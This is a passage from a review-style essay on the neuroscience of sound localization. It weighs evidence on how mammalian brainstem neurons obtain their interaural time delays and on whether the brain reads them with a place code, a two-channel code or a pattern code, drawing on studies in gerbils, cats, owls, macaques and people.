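where ρ is the correlation. At the peak, the cosine is 1 and any fall in ρ lowers the rate by the largest possible amount. A quarter of a cycle from the peak, where the curve is steepest, the cosine is zero and ρ makes no difference. So a neuron that is best placed to detect a change in direction is worst placed to detect a change in correlation. People do both tasks best with sounds near the midline, which is hard to explain if all their neurons have steep slopes there and none has a peak.

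By this formula, the conflict is fairly mild for a best delay of one eighth of a cycle, because the cosine at zero ITD is still 0.71. The conflict seems to be worse in real neurons. Joris and Yin's example, a 430 Hz midbrain neuron, has a best delay of 0.13 of a cycle, which is typical of the neurons in the guinea pig study. Its firing at zero ITD hardly changed when the experimenters reduced the correlation.

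The argument counts against a brain with only two kinds of timing neuron, and Joris and Yin deny that most mammals have such a brain. They say that describing the neurons in each frequency band as clustered around one eighth of a cycle ignores how widely the best delays are scattered. In cats, best delays fill the physiological range in every band up to about 1.5 kHz, and the same is true in guinea pigs, except perhaps below 300 Hz. The gerbil was the only clear exception, and the published gerbil sample contained 16 neurons.

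Brand and colleagues described their recordings as inconsistent with a map of auditory space, but they inferred this from the values of the best delays. They had not shown that neurons at different places in the nucleus had the same best delay. The inference is reasonable for gerbils, because neurons in a band can't form a map of delays if they all have much the same best delay. It is not reasonable for cats or guinea pigs, whose best delays vary enough that the neurons could form a map. Joris and Yin pointed out that none of the new studies had tested for a map by comparing neurons' best delays with their positions.

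## 2006 to 2026: what delays the signal in mammals

Axons and inhibition both seemed to produce too little delay, so physiologists also looked at the cochlea and the neurons' electrical properties. They tested all four possible sources of delay in gerbils. Any explanation had to fit three findings: most neurons respond best when the sound reaches the opposite ear first, best delays shorten as best frequency rises, and best delays rarely exceed half a cycle of the best frequency.

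### Fixed times and fixed fractions of a cycle

The test that Rose's group used in the 1960s, with tones of several frequencies, helps to separate the candidates. A longer path alone gives a neuron the same best delay for every tone, but in many neurons the best delay combines a fixed time, the characteristic delay, with a fixed fraction of a cycle, the characteristic phase:

best delay = characteristic delay + characteristic phase ÷ frequency.

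A neuron with a characteristic delay of 200 µs and a characteristic phase of 0.2 of a cycle has a best delay of 400 µs at 1 kHz and 300 µs at 2 kHz.

Plauška (2021), in *Sound Source Localization Mechanisms in Gerbil Medial Superior Olive*, explains that axons alone should give a characteristic phase of zero, because an impulse travels along an axon at the same speed whatever sound triggers it. Recorded phases cluster at or slightly above zero. But all five studies that Plauška cites found some neurons with clearly different values, and some neurons don't fit this formula at all. In these neurons, axons could supply the fixed time but not the rest of the delay.

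The shortening of best delays from one neuron to the next is a separate problem, which longer low-frequency axons could still explain.

### Longer axons that conduct faster

Anatomists who traced axons in cats found that axon length could not explain the range of best delays. But the delay also depends on how fast impulses travel along the axon. They travel faster when the axon is thicker and the gaps in its myelin sheath are farther apart. In chicks, the axon from the opposite ear is on average more than 1.6 mm longer than the one from the near ear, but impulses travel along it faster, which makes up for the extra length.

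In gerbils, the route from the opposite ear is about 2.1 mm longer than the route from the ear on the same side, Seidl and Rubel reported in 2016. According to Plauška, this would add between 267 and 1,069 µs if impulses travelled at the same speed along both routes, which is at least twice the largest ITD that a gerbil's head can produce. But the longer axons are also thicker, and their myelin segments are 1.85 times as long. In birds, a similar ratio more than doubles the speed, so in gerbils much of the extra distance may cause no delay.

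These findings make the axonal explanation harder to rule out, because differences in conduction speed might produce the delays that differences in axon length can't. The cat studies found no significant difference in thickness between axons from the two sides, but speed could still vary from one end of the nucleus to the other. The findings also make the explanation harder to test, because a neuron's best delay no longer follows from the lengths of its axons. When Plauška wrote in 2021, physiologists had not yet linked the measurements of myelin to the best delays of particular neurons.

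Recordings from young gerbils suggest that the delays change with age. Sierksma and Borst (2024), in *Developmental fine-tuning of medial superior olive neurons mitigates their predisposition*, found that shortly after gerbils begin to hear, signals from the opposite ear take clearly longer to arrive than those from the near ear. At this age, the neurons' best delays have the opposite ear leading by even more than in adults. Over the following weeks, signals from both ears speed up and the gap between them shrinks. In a computer model, a learning rule that changes synapse strength according to when the neuron fires could produce this adjustment. If the brain works this way, it wouldn't have to grow each axon to exactly the right length.

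### Does inhibition set the delay?

Brand and colleagues had moved the best delays of five gerbil neurons towards zero by blocking inhibition with strychnine. Joris and Yin objected that the drug might have affected only the response to the start of the sound. *Functional roles of synaptic inhibition in auditory temporal processing* (Pecka, 2008) addresses this objection with a larger set of experiments from the laboratory that ran the Brand study.

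Pecka and his colleagues recorded from 62 neurons in anaesthetized gerbils. Of the 56 with a known best frequency, 55 fired most when the opposite ear led, and only 10 had best delays within the gerbil's physiological range. When they applied strychnine to six neurons, the best delays moved towards zero by an average of 0.13 cycles. Four of the six kept firing throughout the sound, and in all four the shift was still significant when they excluded the first 10 milliseconds of the response. This is a good answer to Joris and Yin, but the study included some of the data published in 2002, so it was not an independent replication.

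The strychnine experiments could not show whether the timing of the inhibition mattered, because inhibition that built up during a sound might also change a neuron's best delay. Pecka's group therefore released glycine, the natural inhibitory transmitter, at a steady rate beside the neurons. If a steady build-up of inhibition causes the delay, extra glycine should move the best delay further from zero or only make the neuron fire less. If brief, well-timed pulses of inhibition cause it, steady glycine should mask the pulses and move the best delay towards zero. The best delay moved significantly towards zero in nine of 11 neurons, and the average shift for all 11 was 0.10 of a cycle.

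The shapes of the curves also fitted the timed-pulse explanation. Strychnine widened the curves on the side where the near ear leads, as expected if it removes pulses that cut off the start of the opposite ear's excitation. Glycine narrowed them on the other side.

In work published in 2013, a group in Rotterdam that included Marcel van der Heijden, Gerard Borst and Plauška looked for these pulses in the neurons' inputs. They pressed a glass pipette against each neuron to record both its own impulses and the small voltage changes caused by its inputs. They checked the method in brain slices by also recording from inside the same cells. In living gerbils, they recorded 19 neurons this way and three more from inside.

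The group played binaural beats, in which the tones at the two ears differed by 4 Hz. Inhibitory synapses lie on the cell body, where signals from both ears meet. A pulse of inhibition triggered by one ear should therefore weaken any signal from the other ear that arrives at the same time.

The group found no such effect. Adding the average responses to each ear alone reproduced the response to both together. The sum accounted for 97.9 per cent of the variation in voltage in one example, and it also fit well across the sample. The recordings also lacked the dip in voltage that should appear just before each excitatory input if inhibition arrives first. The timing of the inputs predicted the best delay quite accurately, with a correlation of 0.84 between predicted and measured values.

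A neuron that only adds its inputs can still detect coincidences well if its firing rate rises much more steeply than its voltage. At the best delay, these neurons fired on average 3.8 times as much to sound in both ears as the sum of their responses to each ear alone.

The recordings also suggested why neurons fire less at the worst ITD than for a sound in one ear. When only one ear hears a tone, the other still supplies random inputs, and some of them coincide with the tone's inputs by chance. When both ears hear the tone, each ear's inputs arrive mostly during one part of the tone's cycle. At the worst ITD those parts don't overlap, so few inputs coincide, and inhibition isn't needed to explain the low firing rate.

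The Rotterdam laboratory later got a similar result with a different sound. For *Somatic Integration of Incoherent Dendritic Inputs in the Gerbil Medial Superior Olive* (2023), Mackenbach and Borst played a separate set of 15 tones to each ear so that they could identify each ear's contribution from its frequencies. The voltage changes caused by one ear's tones depended little on whether the other ear heard anything.

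In 2015 Tom Franken, Philip Joris and their colleagues published evidence that the strychnine shift was a side effect. According to Plauška, they first repeated the experiment with the original method, which uses an electric current to release the drug. Best delays again moved towards zero, but firing also kept falling, and within 15 minutes the neurons were no longer measurably sensitive to ITD. The group then released strychnine by pressure, which limits how much builds up. The neurons fired more, as expected when inhibition is blocked, but their best delays did not shift significantly. In brain slices, high concentrations of strychnine also blocked a type of channel that helps set the neuron's resting voltage and speed.

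This evidence greatly weakens the case from strychnine, but it doesn't explain why glycine moved the best delays. One possibility is that steady glycine changes the neuron's electrical properties as well as masking its natural inhibition. Pecka notes that this could speed up the neuron's voltage changes, though he thinks it would add to the masking effect rather than replace it.

Inhibition also still seems too slow. The original computer model needed inhibitory events lasting about 0.1 milliseconds, but inhibitory currents measured in slices took at least 3.9 milliseconds to decay. In 2014 a slice study that generally supported the theory found that inhibition from the opposite ear alone could shift the best delay by only about 50 µs, and inhibition from both ears by about 150 µs. *Yes, there is a medial nucleus of the trapezoid body in humans* (2015) still says that the timing of inhibition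 probably matters, because the circuit is so fast and its inhibitory inputs are placed so precisely on the cell body, but it also says that the recordings from living animals are controversial.

### Delays inside the neuron

The neuron itself might treat signals from the two ears differently. *Asymmetric Excitatory Synaptic Dynamics Underlie Interaural Time Difference Processing* (2010) proposes that they produce voltage changes of different shapes. In slices, the voltage rose more slowly for inputs from the opposite ear, which gives potassium channels more time to open and counteract the rise. The neuron would then fire most readily when the faster-rising input from the near ear arrived first. An earlier model placed the neuron's axon on the dendrite that receives input from the near ear, so that signals from the two ears would trigger impulses after different delays.

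The Rotterdam recordings supported neither idea. The voltage rose about equally steeply for both ears, and the time from input to impulse differed between the ears by an average of only 5 µs, with a standard deviation of 16 µs.

Franken's group found a different kind of delay, which depends on the neuron's recent history. They recorded from inside neurons and used the responses to sound in each ear alone to predict the best delay for sound in both ears. The prediction was wrong by more than 100 µs in half of the data sets.

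The group traced the errors to small inputs that arrived shortly before the main ones. Channels in the membrane respond to an early input and make the neuron less ready to fire when the main input arrives. If the pattern of early inputs differs between the two ears, then at some ITDs an early input will arrive just before the main inputs coincide. The neuron fires less at those ITDs, so the peak of its curve shifts. Jeffress had assigned delay to the axons and coincidence detection to the neuron, but here detection also adds a delay.

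This conflicts with the Rotterdam results. In a 2016 study, Plauška and colleagues also predicted best delays from the responses to each ear alone, with errors of at most 50 µs. Plauška thinks the choice of sounds may explain part of the difference. The Rotterdam group played fairly quiet mixtures of tones, while Franken's group played single tones at 70 decibels, usually far from the neuron's best frequency. Loud, low tones often cause several bursts of input per cycle. Most natural sounds contain many frequencies, and few are louder than 60 decibels, so the extra delay may be smaller outside the laboratory. But in eight neurons, Franken's group also saw early inputs suppress firing during broadband noise, so the mechanism isn't limited to loud tones.

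Franken's group also compared neurons' best delays with their positions, as Joris and Yin had called for in 2007. In gerbils they found no relation between best delay and position from front to back, the direction in which Yin and Chan had found a rough gradient in cats. Plauška takes this as evidence against a map in mammals generally. It is strong evidence against a map in gerbils, but Joris and Yin had already treated gerbils as an exception, and it doesn't settle the question for cats.

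### Mismatched places in the two cochleae

The cochlea could delay a signal before it reaches any axon. Sound travels along the cochlea's membrane as a wave, from the high-frequency end to the low-frequency end. A neuron's input from the opposite ear may come from slightly further along the membrane than its input from the near ear. The wave would reach that place later, so the opposite ear's signal would arrive late even if the axons were identical. Researchers call this difference in place a cochlear disparity.

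Let *d* be the distance between the two places, λ the wavelength of the wave on the membrane and *f* its frequency. The wave travels at a speed of λ*f*, so

delay = *d* ÷ (λ*f*).

Multiplying by the frequency gives the delay as a fraction of a cycle:

delay × *f* = *d* ÷ λ.

A disparity of one eighth of a wavelength therefore causes a delay of one eighth of a cycle, which is the average in guinea pigs. If disparities are about the same fraction of a wavelength in every frequency band, best delays will shorten as best frequency rises. Best delays will also stay within half a cycle unless the two places are more than half a wavelength apart. Small disparities are more likely, because inputs from distant places would respond best to quite different frequencies.

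The effect of a disparity also depends on the tone's frequency, which could explain why one neuron's best delay changes with frequency. Benichoux and colleagues found that the ITDs of real sounds vary with frequency in much the same way as the best delays of neurons in the cat's midbrain. Such neurons may therefore match the sounds that reach a cat from particular places better than neurons with one fixed delay would.

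But random disparities can't explain why most neurons respond best when sound reaches the opposite ear first. Benichoux and colleagues showed that this bias requires either a systematic disparity, with the opposite ear's inputs tuned to lower frequencies, or an extra delay in the axons.

Plauška, van der Heijden and Borst tested the theory in gerbils in 2017, using mixtures of 30 tones between 50 and 3,000 Hz. They played the mixtures to each ear alone to find which frequencies each ear's inputs responded to best, and to both ears with different ITDs to find each neuron's best delay.

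Across 78 neurons, the best frequencies for the two ears differed by up to 400 Hz, enough to cause a large delay. But the average difference was only 8 Hz (standard deviation 115 Hz), so the inputs from the opposite ear were not systematically tuned to lower frequencies.

The group could compare the measured best delay with the delay that the disparity should cause for 40 neurons, and the correlation was −0.012. If disparities were the main source of delay, a line through the points should have a slope of about 1, but the slope was −0.22, well within the range expected by chance. The group had to estimate the wavelengths from cats, chinchillas and guinea pigs because nobody had measured them in gerbils. Plauška argues that correcting for the gerbil's shorter cochlea would make the predicted delays larger, so the theory should have been easier to confirm.

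The group also tried to bypass the wave by stimulating both cochleae electrically. This worked well enough in only three of 18 neurons. In those three, the best delays for electrical stimulation differed from those for sound by 200 to 260 µs, in both directions. The cochlea may therefore contribute substantially to the delay in individual neurons, even though disparities don't predict best delays across the population.

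The group concluded by elimination that axons are the most likely main source of the delay, so the conclusion is only as strong as the evidence against the alternatives. It doesn't explain why best delays in these recordings shortened as best frequency rose, with a correlation of −0.57. A cochlear disparity could have explained the trend, but the measured disparities didn't match the delays. Plauška also accepts that axons alone can't explain why a single neuron's best delay changes with the tone. In 2018 van der Heijden suggested that the cochlea's hair cells might shift the phase of the signal, but nobody had tested this when Plauška wrote.

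The 2017 Rotterdam recordings also differed from Pecka's in the share of neurons that responded best to ITDs within the gerbil's physiological range, which was 57 per cent in Rotterdam and 18 per cent in Pecka's sample. Plauška suggests that this may be because the Rotterdam group played quieter sounds with many frequencies instead of single tones. If so, the evidence that most peaks lie outside the physiological range depends partly on the sounds that experimenters choose.

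*Cellular and synaptic specializations for sub-millisecond precision in the mammalian auditory brainstem*, a 2025 review, reports general agreement that these neurons detect coincidences, but describes the origin of their internal delays and the role of inhibition as "still actively debated".

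## 2004 to 2026: how the brain reads the timing neurons

Later stages of the brain have to turn the firing of the timing neurons into a direction, whatever delays the signals. They could infer it from which neurons are most active (a place code) or from the balance of activity between the two sides of the brain (a two-channel code). By 2004 the owl had become the standard example of the place code and the gerbil of the two-channel code. Harper and McAlpine (2004), in *Optimal neural population coding of an auditory spatial cue*, argued that one principle could explain both animals: each animal's best delays should be those that let it measure naturally occurring ITDs as accurately as possible.

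### Why the best arrangement depends on head size and frequency

Harper and McAlpine simulated a population of noisy neurons and looked for the set of best delays that gave the smallest error across the physiological range. For a pure tone, the answer depends on the largest ITD multiplied by the frequency, which is the largest phase difference that the head can produce. For a gerbil hearing 500 Hz this is

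120 µs × 500 Hz = 0.06 of a cycle,

and for an owl hearing 5 kHz it is

250 µs × 5,000 Hz = 1.25 cycles.

A neuron is most useful for measuring small changes in ITD where its curve is steep. Suppose the gerbil's neurons have best delays of one eighth of a cycle. By the cosine formula, the slope of each curve stays above about 40 per cent of its maximum from far left to far right, so every neuron is useful for every direction. Two groups of neurons, one for each side, are then enough, and their peaks can lie outside the physiological range.

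The owl's ITDs span two and a half cycles at 5 kHz, so every neuron's curve has several peaks and troughs within that range. Near each peak or trough, a small change in ITD hardly affects the neuron's firing. The owl needs other neurons whose curves are steep at those ITDs, and the optimal arrangement spreads the neurons' best delays evenly. For people, Harper and McAlpine calculated that an even spread is optimal above 400 Hz and that two separate groups are optimal below it.

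Jeffress's model requires an even spread within the physiological range, but this argument for it is based on the slopes of the tuning curves, so it would hold even if the brain never identified the most active neuron.

### The test in five species

In 2014 Harper and colleagues compared this optimal-coding model with recordings from five mammals. The model predicts that, in an animal with a large enough head, the arrangement will change several times as frequency rises.

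| Largest ITD × frequency (cycles) | Predicted best delays |
|---|---|
| Below 0.12 | Two groups outside the physiological range |
| Lower part of 0.12 to 0.5 | One group at zero, with others on either side |
| Upper part of 0.12 to 0.5 | Two groups inside the range |
| Above about 0.5 | An even spread |

In a macaque, the two outside groups should appear below 209 Hz and the even spread above about 1 kHz. For a person, these limits should be roughly 170 and 720 Hz. A gerbil's head is so small that the two outside groups should appear at nearly all the frequencies where the gerbil uses ITDs.

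For the kangaroo rat, gerbil and cat, Harper and colleagues read the values off published graphs. The guinea pig data came from midbrain recordings, and the macaque data from 248 neurons in the auditory cortex of two awake monkeys. The table shows how many best delays lay outside the physiological range at the low frequencies where the model predicts that most should.

| Animal | Frequencies below (Hz) | Best delays outside the range |
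|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo rat | 1,143 | 48 of 56 (86%) |
| Gerbil | 1,000 | 28 of 34 (82%) |
| Guinea pig | 369 | 69 of 94 (73%) |
| Cat | 387 | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| Macaque | 209 | 51 of 78 (65%) |

The cat's figure is the most awkward for the usual form of Jeffress's model, because cats had provided the model's best support in mammals. These shares are evidence against best delays that stay within the physiological range, but they don't establish that the neurons form two groups. Below the limit of 0.12, the range covers less than a quarter of a cycle, so more than three quarters of best delays would fall outside it even if they were spread evenly across the whole cycle.

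The 1,280 macaque measurements were enough to test whether best delays are evenly spread. Below 1 kHz, the spread was clearly uneven. From 1 kHz upwards, it was indistinguishable from even, although Harper and colleagues accept that the test could have missed a slight unevenness. The arrangement therefore seems to change with frequency within a single species. Neither a two-channel code at all frequencies nor Jeffress's model in its usual form predicts this.

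The evidence for the intermediate stages is weaker. To detect two groups inside the range, Harper and colleagues tested whether fewer best delays lay within 0.075 of a cycle of zero than just beyond it. They found a significant dip between 500 and 1,000 Hz in guinea pigs, between 600 and 800 Hz in macaques, and between 1,000 and 1,250 Hz in cats, where they had only 14 values. Most of these results were barely significant, and they came from about a dozen tests. The arrangement also changed at higher frequencies in cats than in guinea pigs, although the two animals' heads produce similar ITDs. Harper and colleagues suggest that cats, as predators, concentrate on sounds in front of them, which is plausible, but they proposed this to explain a mismatch with the model.

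None of the guinea pig, cat or macaque data came from the medial superior olive, so the test applies better to the neurons available to later stages of processing than to the original coincidence detectors. This may not matter much for the question of how the brain reads the timing neurons.

### When adding up the neurons works

We can't tell how the brain uses neurons' best delays from the delays alone. One way to study this is to record many neurons and measure how well a computer can work out the ITD from their firing.

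Lesica, Lingner and Grothe (2010), in *Population Coding of Interaural Time Differences in Gerbils and Barn Owls*, first measured how well gerbils locate low-frequency noise. The animals could choose the correct one of two loudspeakers when these were 7 to 20 degrees apart, with a median of 14 degrees, which corresponds to an ITD of about 21 µs. The researchers then recorded from 112 neurons in the gerbil midbrain while playing noise at nine ITDs, spaced 34 µs apart. They tested how well a computer could identify the ITD from each neuron's firing separately and from the neurons' total firing.

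In gerbils, the neurons' total firing worked just as well as separate data from each neuron. Nearly all the neurons fired more as the sound moved towards the opposite ear, so adding up their firing lost no information. In the same analysis of 58 neurons from the external nucleus of the owl's midbrain, with ITDs about 5 µs apart, the computer was nearly perfect when given each neuron's firing separately, but with only the total it did worse as the number of neurons grew. The owl's neurons fired most at different ITDs, so their total firing barely changed from one ITD to another.

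The owl result is strong evidence that an owl can't judge direction from the total activity of this nucleus. It doesn't settle whether the owl uses the peaks or the slopes of its neurons' curves, since both methods depend on knowing which neuron fired. For gerbils, the result shows only that the brain *could* use the total. The task was also unusually easy, because the computer always received the same burst of noise at the same loudness, so any consistent change in the total had to come from the ITD.

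Lesica and colleagues also mention a problem for the optimal-coding model. It predicts that owls should have two groups of neurons for low frequencies, but recordings published in 2007 suggested that the owl's arrangement at those frequencies is also like Jeffress's. How serious the problem is depends on which frequencies count as low. With the limit of 0.12 of a cycle and a largest ITD of 250 µs, the model predicts two groups tuned outside the owl's ITD range only below about 480 Hz, far below the frequencies owls use to hunt. If owls have an even spread below 480 Hz too, they may have inherited one design for all frequencies instead of the best design for each.

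### Three readouts of a simulated brain

Outside the laboratory, sounds differ in loudness and frequency content, and other noises interfere. Goodman, Benichoux and Brette (2013), in *Decoding neural responses to temporal cues for sound localization*, tested whether the same readouts still work under these conditions. Recording the responses of hundreds of neurons to 11 hours of sound each would have taken more than seven months, so they simulated up to 480 neurons instead. The simulated neurons had the same spread of best delays as those recorded in guinea pigs or cats.

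Goodman, Benichoux and Brette compared three main ways of estimating the ITD:

- The peak readout takes the best delay of the most active neuron. A smoothed version averages neurons with similar best delays first, to reduce the noise.
- The two-channel readout subtracts the total activity on one side from that on the other and divides by the overall total.
- The pattern readout compares the firing of all the neurons with their average firing at each possible ITD, and picks the ITD that matches best.

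If *r* is a neuron's firing now and *p* its average firing at one of the possible ITDs, the match is

Σ*rp* ÷ √(Σ*r*² × Σ*p*²),

where each sum runs over all the neurons. The match is 1 when the two patterns have the same shape. Doubling the firing of every neuron leaves it unchanged, so only the relative activity of the neurons matters. A layer of neurons could do most of this calculation, with the strength of each synapse representing a value of *p*.

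The two-channel readout did well on easy tasks. When Goodman and colleagues calibrated and tested it on noise in the same narrow frequency band, it beat both peak readouts in the guinea pig model and nearly equalled the pattern readout up to about 1 kHz. This agrees with Lesica's results in gerbils. In the cat model, it beat the smoothed peak readout only below 600 Hz.

The readout based on the difference between the two sides did much worse when the sound's frequencies changed, because that difference depends on phase. For neurons with best delays of one eighth of a cycle, an ITD of 100 µs produces a difference of 42 per cent of the maximum rate for a 1 kHz tone but only 22 per cent for a 500 Hz tone. A readout calibrated at 1 kHz would therefore estimate the 500 Hz tone's ITD as 50 µs and place the sound too near the midline. In the simulations, noise with more energy at low frequencies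 caused an error in the same direction. Correcting for each neuron's best frequency helped but didn't remove the problem.

Background noise has a similar effect because it makes the signals at the two ears less alike. When their correlation falls to a half, the difference between the sides also falls to a half. With enough noise, even the smoothed peak readout did better than the two-channel one. The pattern readout did best throughout.

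The pattern readout did better because the neurons varied in their best delays. When Goodman and colleagues made the simulated neurons' best delays more uniform, it did little better than the two-channel readout, and its advantage returned when they restored the natural scatter. That scatter had been a problem for both sides of the debate, because it makes a map less orderly and blurs the division between two groups, but a pattern readout can use it.

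The pattern readout also worked with only one side of the brain. When Goodman and colleagues removed all the neurons with best delays on one side and recalibrated the readout, it was about as accurate as before for sounds on the side that the remaining neurons preferred, but much less accurate for sounds on the other. Damage to one inferior colliculus affects cats and people in much the same way, as Joris and Yin had stressed when they argued against the two-channel code.

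The next table compares average errors for the two-channel readout, using realistic head acoustics, with those of real listeners.

| Listener | Two-channel readout | Real listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 5° | 2–4° |
| Human | About 10° at best | About 5° |
| Barn owl | More than 30° | Less than 10° |

The owl's figure is strong evidence against a two-channel code, though few people had proposed one for owls. The cat's figure is weaker evidence, because the measurements from real cats cover mainly sounds near the midline. Nobody knows the distribution of best delays in people, so Goodman and colleagues tried three guesses. They also had no comparable measurements for guinea pigs, so a two-channel code could still be good enough for a small mammal. The pattern readout made almost no errors in the cat model, fewer than any real cat makes. Goodman and colleagues expected this, because a real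 brain has to cope with far more variety than they simulated.

It isn't surprising that the pattern readout did better, because it has all the information that the two-channel readout has, and more. Its success shows that the extra information is useful, but not that the brain uses it, and Goodman and colleagues don't suggest that the brain works in exactly this way. A fairer comparison might be with a two-channel readout that compares the sides separately in each frequency band. That should handle changes in frequency better, but it would still need both sides of the brain, and background noise would still impair it. It would also be partway to a pattern code, because it keeps track of which neurons fired.

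Some recordings also support the pattern code. Goodman and colleagues cite a 2013 study of midbrain neurons in which a readout that kept the neurons separate performed better than a two-channel one. Wood, Town and Bizley (2019), in *Neurons in primary auditory cortex represent sound source location*, found the same in the auditory cortex of ferrets that were judging where sounds came from. In macaques, *Populations of auditory cortical neurons can accurately encode acoustic space* reports that only one of six cortical areas contained enough information to explain how well the animals locate sounds. All three studies measured the information available to later stages, so they have the same limitation as the simulations.

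The pattern code keeps Jeffress's idea that the brain must track which neurons are firing, but it needs no map and gives no special role to the most active neuron. It might also fit the owl. According to Goodman and colleagues, owls underestimate how far to the side a source is, and a 2011 study explained this as a built-in expectation that sounds come from the front. A readout that averaged over the owl's whole map could produce this bias, because most of the map's neurons represent the space in front, but it is not obvious why a readout that only found the peak would do so.

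### Softer sounds seem nearer the middle

Researchers can't usually record single neurons in people, so they have looked for illusions that one readout should cause and another should not. *Population rate-coding predicts correctly that human sound localization depends on sound intensity* (Ihlefeld, Alamatsaz and Shapley, 2019) tested whether loudness changes where people hear a sound.

If a 500 Hz tone leads by 200 µs at the right ear, neurons with best delays of one eighth of a cycle fire at 99 per cent of their maximum on the left side of the brain and 58 per cent on the right, a difference of about 42 points. If the tone is then made so quiet that every neuron fires half as much, the difference falls to 21 points, the same as for a tone at the original loudness with an ITD of about 95 µs. If the brain subtracts one side from the other, the quiet tone should therefore seem nearer the midline.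 In a place code, the peak of activity should stay where it was, though it might become harder to find.

Ten listeners heard low-frequency noise through earphones and marked on a touchscreen how far to the side it seemed to be. The noise had ITDs of up to 375 µs to either side and was 5 to 25 decibels above the quietest level each listener could hear. Earlier experiments had given mixed results, perhaps because many used louder sounds. At those louder levels, the neurons already fire near their maximum and both codes predict no shift.

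Softer sounds did seem nearer the midline. Parts of the softest noise might have been inaudible, so Ihlefeld and colleagues repeated the experiment with noise that was about equally audible at all frequencies, and the shift remained. It was small, but with 1,100 trials per listener in each experiment, it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The result is evidence against a place code in which the brain simply finds the peak, but much less clearly evidence for two channels. The reviewers of Ihlefeld and colleagues' paper, including Catherine Carr of the owl experiments, objected that the test depends on how the brain reads each code as well as on the code itself. If the brain divided one side's activity by the other's, the ratio in the example would be 1.7 for both the loud and the quiet tone, and a two-channel code would predict no shift. A place code could also produce a shift if the brain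 added up the neurons' activity with different weights and didn't correct for the total. Ihlefeld and colleagues accept in the published paper that the finding specifically supports subtracting one side's activity from the other's.

A pattern code might also be consistent with the test results. In Goodman's simulations, background noise shifted the pattern readout's estimates slightly towards the midline. Near the threshold of hearing, the neurons' own random firing could have a similar effect. Ihlefeld and colleagues didn't test a pattern readout, so this remains a guess.

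### Brain recordings in people

Electroencephalography (EEG) and magnetoencephalography (MEG) can measure the activity of large groups of neurons from outside the head. EEG detects the brain's electrical signals and MEG detects its magnetic fields. Neurons respond less to a sound if they have just responded to another, and Salminen, May and colleagues (2009) used this effect in *A Population Rate Code of Auditory Space in the Human Cortex*. They played pairs of sounds from different directions and used MEG to measure how much the first sound weakened the response to the second. When both sounds came from the same side, they seemed to activate the same population of neurons, however far apart they were. That fits two broadly tuned groups better than a map of narrowly tuned neurons. But the sounds contained all the cues of real sources, including differences in level between the ears, so the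 result isn't specific to ITD.

In *The neural representation of an auditory spatial cue in the primate cortex* (2024), Undurraga, Luke and colleagues varied the ITD of sounds played through earphones and recorded MEG and EEG. As the ITD grew, the brain's response rose and fell repeatedly, and so did listeners' ratings of how the sounds seemed.

This pattern can be used to infer which best delays exist. If people had detectors for every ITD, including very long ones, each new ITD would excite different neurons and the total response should stay fairly steady. If best delays stop at a fraction of a cycle, no neurons are tuned to longer ITDs, and the response becomes strong again only when the ITD brings the two signals back into step. A model that limited best delays to a narrow range, which depended on the frequency of the sound, fitted the recordings well. Once head size was allowed for,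 its distribution of best delays was very similar to the one recorded in macaques.

So the study is good evidence against an equal range of best delays in every frequency band, and against the long internal delays that some models of human hearing had assumed. It can't show how the brain reads the neurons, because MEG and EEG add up the activity of huge numbers of cells, and the sum would look much the same whether later stages used the balance between the two sides or the whole pattern.

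A press release from Macquarie University, reprinted by Neuroscience News as *New Study Redefines Human Sound Localization*, went further, announcing that the researchers had "debunked a 75-year-old theory". McAlpine, one of the researchers, said that people, monkeys, guinea pigs and gerbils are all alike in this respect. They may well share a principle, but McAlpine's earlier work with Harper predicts that this principle leads to different arrangements in large and small heads. In macaques, the best delays above 1 kHz look much as Jeffress's model predicts.

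Joris and Yin had argued that the two-channel code couldn't explain how well people detect faint sounds in noise, and this was its weakest point. *A hemispheric two-channel code accounts for binaural unmasking in humans* proposes that adding a tone to noise makes the timing and level differences between the ears fluctuate, and that the balance between the two channels fluctuates with them. Its model accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in results across eight listening studies. People's ability to hear sounds in noise is therefore no longer a reason to prefer a bank of delay lines, though the model's success doesn't rule out delay lines.

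Another line of work extends the optimal-coding argument to consider how reliable ITDs are, as well as how large they can be. *Natural ITD statistics predict human auditory spatial perception* used the acoustics of human heads to estimate how quickly the ITD changes with direction and how much it varies over time. Both affect how well a listener could tell two directions apart, and the study found that they predict people's performance. Any readout adapted to natural sounds might show the same pattern.

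Much of the evidence from people comes from earphones, which may be a problem. *Localization of Free-Field Sound Sources* (2026) compared how people who had had mild strokes located low-frequency noise from loudspeakers and similar noise in earphones. Two patients heard the earphone sounds as too far to the right but showed no such bias with loudspeakers. A third did normally with earphones, but their answers with loudspeakers fell into two clusters. Most models of either kind treat the two tasks as nearly the same calculation and can't explain these results.

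## Whether the hypothesis shortened the work

Jeffress published his theory in 1948, and Carr and Konishi published their first paper on the owl's delay lines in 1988. The 40-year gap suggests that the theory may not have helped much. But Konishi and Knudsen published their first paper on owl neurons with spatial receptive fields in 1977, and finding the circuit within 11 years of that paper was fast.

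### Counting the years

| Starting point | End point | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffress's article (1948) | Delay lines in the owl (1988) | 40 |
| Payne's talk, which interested Konishi in owls (1963) | Delay lines in the owl (1988) | 25 |
| First owl neurons with receptive fields in space (1977) | Delay lines in the owl (1988) | 11 |
| Evidence that owls use ongoing time differences (1981) | Delay lines in the owl (1988) | 7 |
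| First ITD-sensitive neurons in the cat (1966) | Rough gradient of best delays in the cat (1990) | 24 |
| Jeffress's article (1948) | First large test of the range of best delays, in guinea pigs (2001) | 53 |
| Jeffress's article (1948) | Brain recordings that tested the range in people (2024) | 76 |

Counting from 1948 makes the theory look worse than it should, because the count includes a delay that no theory could have shortened. Physiologists first recorded ITD-sensitive neurons in the 1960s, so nearly half of the 40 years passed before anyone had such neurons to test.

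Counting from 1977 has the opposite fault. The count starts with a discovery that Konishi credits to a comparison with vision, so the short interval may only reflect a suitable animal and a capable laboratory. It also covers a project that succeeded and leaves out laboratories that found promising neurons but never found a circuit.

The choice of end date matters less. Sullivan and Konishi published the map in the nucleus laminaris in 1986, and Carr and Konishi published the fuller account of the circuit in 1990, so moving the end date within reason changes the totals by at most two years either way.

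Physiologists who worked on cats had the same theory and recorded ITD-sensitive neurons 11 years before Konishi and Knudsen's first paper. By 1990 they had one set of recordings with a scattered gradient, while the owl group had a circuit. The theory can't explain this difference, since both groups had it. The most likely explanation is that the owl has an orderly array of delay lines and the cat has something less orderly, so the theory could speed up the search for such a circuit only in the owl.

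The 53 years before the guinea pig study measure how long a doubtful assumption went unchecked. A theory could shorten the search in owls and lengthen it in mammals, so its effect on each has to be judged separately.

### Was Konishi looking for Jeffress's circuit?

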